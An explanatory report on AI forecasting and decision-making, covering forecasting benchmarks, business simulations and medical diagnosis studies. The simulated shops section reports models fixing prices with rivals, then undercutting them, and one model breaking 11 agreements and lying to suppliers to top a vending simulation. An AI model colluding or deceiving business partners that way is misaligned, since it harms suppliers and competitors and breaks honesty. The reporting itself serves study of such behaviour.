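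AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. These early rankings can change. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still did by mid-April. The institute gave more weight to the market questions, which often concern one-off events that lack a long data series. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

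### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench's human baseline was a snapshot from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but it raises a serious point about how the superforecasters in the baseline worked. About eight people answered each question, largely alone, and they barely revised their forecasts. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who discuss the question and update their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench therefore can't show that an AI system matches a good team of superforecasters.

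The age of the human baseline matters less than it would for a model, since unaided human skill is unlikely to change much in two years. However, the people and the models answered different questions, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing their results becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

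A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which favours the crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

A harder problem is that a model can get a decent score by copying market prices, because they are reasonably accurate. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

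Dominus worked out how decent. The "copier line" is the score for submitting the price in the question set unchanged. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the question set | 70.9 |
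| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus could test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they could see, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. After a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better than the price when tested individually, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to test them individually because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reason is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on much of the same data.

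Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's score, since even up-to-date prices would get only 72.3. The superforecasters could also see market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". But the table makes the achievement less impressive. Copying prices is enough to get most of the way from 50 to 76.6, and half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little to judge.

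The scale can also be misleading. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. The superforecasters' score later fell to 75.6, even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the questions in the pool had become harder, which lowers everyone's converted score.

Other tests of whether AI systems add anything to the market price give mixed results. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench, reports that leading models add almost no information, while superforecasters clearly add some in the one round that has human forecasts. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and its output stated that it relied heavily on the market price. Before the rate cut of September 2025,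 superforecasters stood at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That single success is weak evidence of greater skill, because a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, against 0 for the superforecasters, and a 100% forecast gets the worst possible score when it is wrong.

Betting profits suggest the opposite, because a bettor can't get rich by agreeing with the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and we hear much less about the bots that lost money. Alexander also thinks part of the advantage is speed, since a bot can check hundreds of markets a week and bet on any that are mispriced. The developer told him that he couldn't do it again on the same scale because the easy profits were gone.

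Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that every ForecastBench question has a yes-or-no answer. The bakery owner wants to know whether sales will pass £150,000, but if they fall short, it also matters a great deal whether they reach £140,000 or £60,000. The institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. Models also need to write good questions, because an accurate answer to the wrong question won't help the owner. Good Judgment found in its own trials that models wrote poor ones, assuming data that didn't exist or leaving it unclear what would count as "yes". Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that advanced models can now devise their own questions. Neither company offers a measurement of this ability.

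### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs comparisons that avoid several of these problems. It gives the same new questions to AI systems and to a team of ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. Some questions ask for a number or a choice among several outcomes. When Metaculus (2026) launched this programme under the name FutureEval in February, its chief executive said that AI models were "not better than the pros yet".

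Metaculus compares the median forecasts of the two teams with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots gave 65% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score about −21. If the bots gave it 79%, they score about −1.3.

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four comparisons, between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In the last of these, the bots scored −20.0, roughly the gap between 65% and 80%. In spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, they scored −1.25, roughly the gap between 79% and 80%. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may still have been somewhat better, or the bots slightly better. (In July 2026, Good Judgment was still citing the Pros' "large margin", which described the earlier tournaments.)

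The Pros were closer on 64% of the questions, but when the bots were closer, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Metaculus trusts the team comparison more, because luck can easily change the order of a long list of individuals. But a customer who buys one system gets the forecasts of a single bot, and the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros' team.

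The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest, open to both people and AI systems. In the spring 2026 cup, people came first and second and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus's forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%. On 5 September a bot won it, and AI systems also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot, and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

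A single cup can prove that an AI system is able to win under the cup's rules, but not that AI systems forecast better than people, because it has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. If ten bots and ten people of equal skill were in contention, a bot would win half the time, and bots would take both of the top two places 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19). Real rankings are also unstable. Only two of the people in the spring cup's top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had slipped to fortieth.

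The cup's rules may also favour machines. Entrants score more the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so a bot that checks the news every hour gains points over an equally good human forecaster who checks less often. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The spring comparison is better evidence because it scored each forecaster at one moment and used selected professionals. Given both results, the best AI systems are unlikely to be far behind the best people on public questions that resolve within a few months.

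### Can analysis replace judgement?

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which small changes of wording changed a model's choices. One explanation is that models have worse judgement than people, but forecasting needs less judgement than it seems to. People rely on judgement partly because much of what they learn from experience is never written down, and partly because a proper analysis would take too long. The bakery owner might guess that one second shop in three fails, while a forecasting system could find the records of several hundred bakeries that opened second shops and count the failures. If the system can replace guesses with counts at nearly every step, it can make up for a good deal of poor judgement.

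The pattern of results fits this explanation. AI systems caught up first on dataset questions, which mostly require looking up figures and establishing base rates. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots beat the Pros only on numeric questions, by 3.47 points, though there were just 21 of those. ForecastBench's own test models, which lack the tools and scaffolding of the leading entries, barely beat a constant forecast of 50% on market questions when they couldn't see the price. Some of those models are old, so research probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 51.5 and Cassi's 76.6.

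Analysis still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what to count. Suppose 20% of all second shops close within a year, compared with 35% of second bakeries and only 10% of second bakeries whose owners have traded for a decade. A baker with ten years in business who opens a second shop belongs to all three groups. If the 10% figure comes from 20 shops, it reflects two closures, and a third would have raised it to 15%. No calculation can determine how much weight to give each group, but a system that has found all three figures is better placed to judge than an owner who has found none.

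Base rates are also a poor guide when the future stops resembling the past. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Alexander's blog, notes that leading forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. That summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous maths problems, within the year. Some experts regard these misses as one large error, since AI abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from history and adjusts slightly, fails in this field. Metaculus builds that method into its simple bots by telling them to favour the status quo.

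### From forecasts to decisions

Companies already sell these forecasts to people making decisions. Mantic says some customers use its system for trading, and that it supplies a large American company with scenarios for how that company's industry might be regulated. But choosing well requires knowing what would happen under each option, sometimes years ahead, which forecasting tournaments rarely test.

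Comparing options requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if each option were chosen. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. In November 2026 they were preparing a new test.

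Half of ForecastBench's original questions tested the same ability by pairing two events and asking for the chance of both, of each without the other, and of neither. Conditional probabilities can be calculated from the answers. If the owner has a 40% chance of a longer lease, and a 30% chance of getting the lease and also passing £150,000 in sales, her chance of passing £150,000 given the lease is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. The superforecasters never answered these paired questions, because their time was too expensive, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

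Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who is making a choice. Suppose a shop owner may open a second shop next year, when trade in the town is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that she opens it is 80% if trade is good and 20% if trade is bad. Her first shop's sales have a 70% chance of growing if trade is good and a 30% chance if it is bad, whether or not she opens the second. If she opens it, there is an 80% chance that trade is good, so the chance of growth is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If she doesn't, it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%. Both forecasts are correct, but they seem to show that opening a second shop helps the first, when it has no effect.

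She needs a causal forecast, an estimate of what opening the shop would change. She can get one here by asking about good and bad times separately, since in each case the chance of growth is the same with or without the second shop. Ten yes-or-no factors like this would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to consider but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the system left out a factor that mattered.

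Causal forecasts are hard to score because we can't replay history with one thing changed. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. They gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. Then they copied the saved game, changed one thing and played on, so they could score forecasts of the change's effect. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold.

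Nine models from 2025 each forecast the altered games more accurately, on average, when they took the change into account. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 when the government really became a republic. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The model responded to the change itself rather than to the word "if", but adjusted its forecasts in the wrong way. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and Freeciv's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules that real competitors don't. The study also has no useful human baseline, because the ten people who tried a small set of the game's ordinary questions did no better than an uninformed guess.

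Alexander's use of AI forecasts shows why causal questions matter. He asked about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, and got 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen. His allies were putting much of their money and energy into securing such a treaty, and he did not give up on it. He may have rejected an unwelcome answer, as he half admits. But a low probability doesn't settle whether to fund the work, because that also depends on how much the work would raise the probability. A campaign might be a bargain if it would raise the chance from 1% to 2%, but the money would be wasted if the chance would stay at 1% regardless.

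Long-range forecasts are the least tested. ForecastBench began collecting ten-year forecasts in 2024, so the first can't be scored until 2034. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that people still forecast better over periods of years, but AI systems haven't been good for long enough to test this rigorously. Evidence about people's long-range forecasts is also limited, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions just one study of 25-year forecasts. Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that forecasters may learn from short-range questions that things change more slowly than expected, and that this lesson may be wrong for long-range questions.

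In Freeciv, the average Brier score for yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. The models also gave ranges for quantities such as the money in a civilisation's treasury, including a low figure that the true value should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest horizons, the true value fell below that figure about half the time. If the bakery owner used a forecast with that flaw to decide how much to borrow, a year she expected to be that bad only one time in ten would happen about half the time.

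## How good are language models at business decisions?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the task. In the Kickstarter tournament, Csaszar and colleagues found that the best models were far better than managers at predicting which projects would raise the most money. In EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues found that experts wrote much better answers to executives' problems than any model did. Both comparisons have flaws, but the results still differ after correcting for them, because choosing between finished proposals is a different task from writing one.

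### Picking winners on Kickstarter

The tournament's main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and the larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.7. The three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19.

The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its gap with the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so luck probably helped it. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, the models' scores were slightly lower. Gemini and GPT-5 again did well, but no people took part, so the comparison with people comes only from the original 30 projects.

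The people also worked under different conditions from the models. The researchers recruited the managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paid them $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work. Each manager compared only three pairs of projects, so the managers' ranking combines quick choices by hundreds of people, while each model made all 870 comparisons. The investors were students or recent graduates of a business school who had worked in fields such as banking and consulting. They sorted 30 printed summaries by hand, without seeing pictures of the products.

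The models may owe much of their success to knowing what people buy on crowdfunding sites, just as forecasting systems gain from base rates. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software, and the eight that raised the most were all physical products. On the published results, a rule that always ranks physical products above software, and guesses at random between two projects of the same kind, would put 87% of the mixed pairs in the right order. It would get about 69% of all pairs right, slightly more than the best investor's 67%. This comparison isn't fair, because such a rule is easy to find once the results are known. The rule also can't explain all of Gemini's success, because Gemini scored 79%, about ten points higher.

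The managers' one success, choosing a better top five than any investor, also has a simple explanation. The score depended mostly on whether an evaluator had picked two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 69% of all the money in the tournament. A top five that included both captured at least 78% of what the true top five raised, compared with at most about 66% for one that missed either.

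Csaszar and colleagues also checked whether scores on general benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, predicted success in the tournament. Scores on a benchmark of academic knowledge and another of programming had no significant relation to success. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accounted for about a third of the variation between models. The researchers suggest that this kind of foresight depends more on reasoning than on knowing facts, but they call the analysis exploratory. Many of the 19 models are also closely related and gave similar rankings, so they provide less evidence than 19 independent models would. Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom despite high general scores, and the smallest of three Gemma models from Google beat the largest. A company that wants a model to screen proposals would do better to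 test several on its own past cases than to rely on general benchmarks, provided the models can't have seen the results of those cases.

### Does adding a person help?

Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues call it an "augmentation trap" when a company adds a human check to an accurate model and the check makes the decisions worse.

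Averaging helps when two forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose their rankings have correlations a and b with the outcome, and r with each other. The correlation of their equal average with the outcome is then roughly

(a + b) / √(2 + 2r)

With a = 0.74, b = 0.45 and r = 0.58, this gives 0.67, the score the researchers found. Correlations between the investors and the leading models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. If r had been 0.2, the average would have scored 0.77 and beaten Gemini. A person who is less accurate than the model overall can therefore still help if they notice different things, but only adds noise if they see the same things less clearly.

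Everyone in the tournament read the same summaries, so people had little chance to notice different things. The bakery owner, by contrast, may have heard that the high street is about to lose its bus stop, which a summary of the accounts wouldn't show. She should give the model that fact before it makes its forecast, rather than average her hunch with its answer afterwards.

These results come from combining finished rankings. People who work with a model while they decide might do better, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In an experiment by Tim Kanis and two colleagues, managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. With AI help, they considered more factors and felt more overloaded, but their foresight did not improve, according to a summary by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division.

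### Writing plans for executives

EuroExec tests a larger part of the decision. Its 413 questions come from 47 people with business experience in Europe, who based them on cases they had worked on. A typical question describes a company's situation in about 200 words and asks for a plan or recommendation. The person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten points for grading the answers. Two other experts in the field graded each answer without being told which model wrote it. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality.

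Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, the most of the six models tested. Experts solved 92.4%, but they answered only 33 questions. On those same 33 questions, the gap was wider:

| | Questions solved | General quality (1–5) | Checklist points met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |

Fable 5 came close to the experts on general quality but fell far behind on the checklist. The experts had also written the questions and checklists, so it is not surprising that their answers covered the points listed. A fairer test would have asked a different expert, who had never seen the checklist, to answer each question.

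Arnal and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that worked against the models. Before accepting a question, they had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it and another model grade the answer. If the answer met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's writer had to revise the question or the checklist and try again. This took about 30 attempts per question. Some of the revisions probably made the problem harder in a useful way. Others may have added checklist points that few sensible people would think of, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

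In one published example, a German grocery chain wants to raise its profit margin and increase revenue by 20% in five years. It can open 300 shops in Italy, form a joint venture there, or invest mainly in its existing shops while trying out 40 in Italy. The task is to write a one-page memo to the board. The model recommended the third plan, gave clear reasons for rejecting the other two, and said that its choice might not meet the revenue target. It never estimated the plan's cost, which was on the checklist and which any board would want to know. But the checklist also included a year-by-year breakdown of spending and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, which is a lot to expect on one page.

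The two graders agreed that this memo met about two of the eight points and that its reasoning was poor. They disagreed about almost everything else. One gave it 5 out of 5 for both practical advice and communication, and the other gave it 2 for each.

Such disagreements were common. Across the benchmark, two experts ranked a pair of answers in the same order roughly 67% of the time by preference and 71% by checklist score. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this noise, and the ten strictest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in nearly the same order. But averaging can't remove a flaw that all the graders share, such as a bad checklist.

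An AI grader, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts about 75% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, and ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did. It also exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 a quality score of 4.54 where people gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where people gave 3.04. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the high agreement as an artefact of this exaggeration, but their measure of agreement depends only on the order of the answers, so exaggeration shouldn't raise it by itself. A simpler explanation is that the AI grader was less noisy than a single person. It seems good enough to find the best of several models, but not to decide whether an answer meets a professional standard.

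The study also probably understates what models can do in practice, because the models had no web search or documents and could not ask questions. Many of the problems depended on local rules that a model could normally look up. Sovrano AI, the company behind EuroExec, works in the field, so an independent repeat would be welcome. Even so, the experts' lead is too large to dismiss. When graders ranked all seven answers to a question by preference, they put the human answer first 74% of the time. A checklist may have influenced that choice, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

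### Why the two results differ

The difference comes more from the tasks than from the age of the models, since the models in EuroExec were newer than those in the tournament and still lost to people. A model can overlook a great deal and still rank two proposals correctly, because it only has to notice which is better, but a single omission can make a plan fail. Suppose a new bakery needs five things to go right, including the lease, the staff and the ovens, and a model has an 80% chance of dealing properly with each. If these chances are independent, only about 33% of its plans will deal properly with all five.

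The studies also define success differently. Money raised is objective, but it is a narrow measure of success and doesn't show whether the product worked. Professional standards cover more of what a manager needs, but nobody carried out the EuroExec plans, so it is unknown whether the experts' preferred answers would have made more money.

Professional readers can prefer the wrong answer. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On a business case that required them to piece together noisy information about a company, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, but they got higher marks for the quality of what they wrote. GPT-4 is now very old, but readers can still be misled, because a well-written recommendation is easier to recognise than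 a correct one.

Current models therefore seem more trustworthy for screening many similar proposals than for producing a plan that nobody will check. The bakery owner, for example, might ask a model to rank ten possible sites, then work through the plan for the best one with someone who has opened a shop before.

### Eight years in charge of a battery company

Neither study required a model to deal with the consequences of its decisions. Allen and McDonald tested this with Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight years. At the start, an established kind of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new kind brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that is too small to pay for everything.

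Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old battery. The new one can replace it only after several years of steady investment, so a player who waits for the downturn to invest has probably waited too long. But a player who moves to the new battery too early runs out of money. The best results usually come from keeping the old business profitable while making modest early investments in the new one.

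The researchers ran 34 models through the simulation and compared their results with past results from 249 MBA students. They hid the names in the case so that models would be less likely to recognise it. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several other models from early 2025 also beat the students' average. Later, more advanced models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the students. They earned high profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best models in the Kickstarter tournament, so their skill at picking winners did not carry over to managing a company.

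How bad these decisions were depends on what the owner wants. The simulation doesn't tell players whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Consider two imaginary companies:

| | Profit | Revenue | New battery | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
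| Company A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Company B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Company B wins easily, but an owner who wanted as much profit as possible before retiring in year eight would prefer Company A. Most owners would also care about what the company is worth at the end, and a company that ignored the new battery usually finishes weaker than it began. The models' strategy was therefore poor for most purposes, though an owner who needed cash would think it better than its score suggests.

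The comparison with students also needs some caution, because they were taking a course on strategic innovation and so had good reason to suspect that the new technology would matter. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the decline may not have continued.

### Simulated shops

More recent models have been tested on running shops. One of the best-known tests is *Vending-Bench* (2025), created by Andon Labs, an AI safety company. In it, a model ran a simulated vending machine, while another AI agent stocked the machine and collected the cash. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version, in which a model must keep the business profitable for a simulated year while dealing with difficult suppliers and delays.

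*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger version of the job. Each model managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock and sent staff to refill the machines, at 35 yuan a visit. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales from real machines, but they had to assume how customers would respond to prices.

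They compared the models with a conventional computer program that follows fixed rules. It decides how much to stock in the same way as the baker who weighs the profit on an extra loaf against the cost of having one left over. It then refills the machines weekly and adjusts prices by trial and error. These were the average results:

| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
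| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

Every run made money. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. Each model had only three runs in a single simulated world, so the order of the weaker models could easily change, but the gap between them and the program is hard to explain by luck. No person tried the task, so we can't tell from these results whether any of the models would beat a human manager.

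The weaker models often lost money through lapses that a competent shop manager would probably have caught. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to add four items to a machine that had been visited the day before and had earned only 5.14 yuan since. Kimi K3 repeatedly ordered the same bundle of 21 products, including 80 more units of one that was not selling, even though it already had 2,158 of them in the warehouse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock and set good prices, but its machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time, even when the warehouse held suitable products.

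Some models also failed to learn from their mistakes. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put four units of a product in each of several machines when only three were left in the warehouse. It corrected the error, then repeated it five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues point out that conditions had changed by then, so this doesn't prove that the models' decisions got worse.

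These failures suggest leaving restocking to a conventional program and asking a model for help with questions that no formula covers, such as whether to put a machine in the new gym. Deciding how many drinks to order is mostly calculation, and conventional programs already do it well. GPT-6.1 Sol's success shows that some models can now do the whole job well, at least in a simulation. But Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and earned about 2.9 times as much.

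Profit is also an incomplete measure of good management. In another Andon Labs test, models ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. A real shopkeeper who fixed prices with rivals could be taken to court, and one who lied to suppliers might soon lose them.

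### Real shops

There is much less evidence from real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people helped with physical work. These offices are an unusual market, because customers who work in AI may enjoy testing such a machine more than most shoppers would.

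Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a similar experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could find suppliers, answer customers and manage stock, but lost money in the first phase. It made mistakes, and customers talked it into discounts. Business improved in the second phase, after the companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional AI agents with their own roles. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear whether the newer model had better judgement or just more help.

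## How good is their judgement in medicine and law?

Doctors often find out eventually what was wrong with a patient, so a diagnosis is easier to score than a business plan. In tests based on written records, language models now diagnose better than the doctors who take the same tests. There is less evidence about how well models choose treatments, and hardly any that patients do better when their doctors use models. In law, no later event proves a judge right or wrong, so even a model with a perfect score on a legal test may not have better judgement than a judge.

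### Second opinions in a Boston emergency department

The most realistic test of diagnosis used patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the records of 76 emergency patients to OpenAI's o1 and to two experienced specialists in internal medicine. For each patient, the model and the doctors separately listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the records for each stage:

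1. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, the records gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's notes.
2. After the emergency doctor's assessment, they gave the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results, scan reports and the doctor's reasoning.
3. At admission, they gave the ward team's notes, including its own assessment and plan.

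Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. These are the shares of lists that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 judged 51 patients correctly, and the better doctor judged 42 correctly. By admission, o1's lead had shrunk to two patients, perhaps because both could by then read what the treating doctors thought.

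TechSpot describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved with treatment and then got worse. The treating doctors suspected the drug was failing. The model, using the same records, raised a possible history of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart, and this turned out to be the explanation.

The study compared the model with only two doctors, and a different pair might have done better or worse. It also included only patients whom the hospital admitted to a general ward or intensive care. Much of triage is recognising who can safely wait or go home, but a model that suspected serious illness in everyone would not have lost points for it in this study. Wei Xing, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be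 concentrated among elderly people, for example, or people with unusual symptoms.

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The right diagnosis was on the model's list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of cases, and at the top in 52%. The model may have seen some of these cases in training. Its list included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out that memorization raised its score.

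In another test, which used teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at naming the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. An average score can hide this weakness, because it counts a missed heart attack the same as a missed sprain.

Both o1 models date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

### Diagnosing one question at a time

In the Boston study, other people had already decided what to ask the patients and which tests to order. Microsoft designed an evaluation that includes these choices. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the same journal into step-by-step investigations. One begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and has not improved on antibiotics. The doctor or model being evaluated can ask about her history,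 order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

A second language model has the full case file and reveals only what the first model, or the doctor, asks for. If the file lacks a test result, the second model invents a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems in eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. An AI grader then compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the software estimates the cost of the tests.

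Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold in which one model plays five roles: keeping a ranked list of likely diagnoses, choosing tests to tell them apart, arguing against the leading diagnosis, rejecting expensive tests that would add little, and checking for mistakes.

In October 2026, Microsoft published new results in *Science* and added 325 cases of patients whom a hospital had admitted from its emergency department. These were the shares of correct diagnoses:

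| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist doctors with reference materials | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| Generalist doctors without them | 22% | – |

The headline of *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) compares the system with doctors who had no reference materials. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, and the system was 2.3 times as accurate as they were on the journal cases. The second comparison is fairer, because doctors look things up at work. They also refer patients to specialists, and a generalist would probably do so with a case unusual enough for a medical journal.

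Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model rather than the five roles. According to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), GPT-5 alone diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases correctly, with tests costing an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding the five roles saved about $3,000 per case and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. On the emergency cases, the roles made almost no difference to cost or accuracy.

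The scores on the emergency cases also depend on the accuracy of the answer key. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records in the full collection and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the other records had errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them, barely more than MAI-DxO. The clinicians may have started with the most doubtful records, in which case the rest would have a lower error rate. Either way, some of the doctors' and the system's answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

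### From diagnosis to treatment

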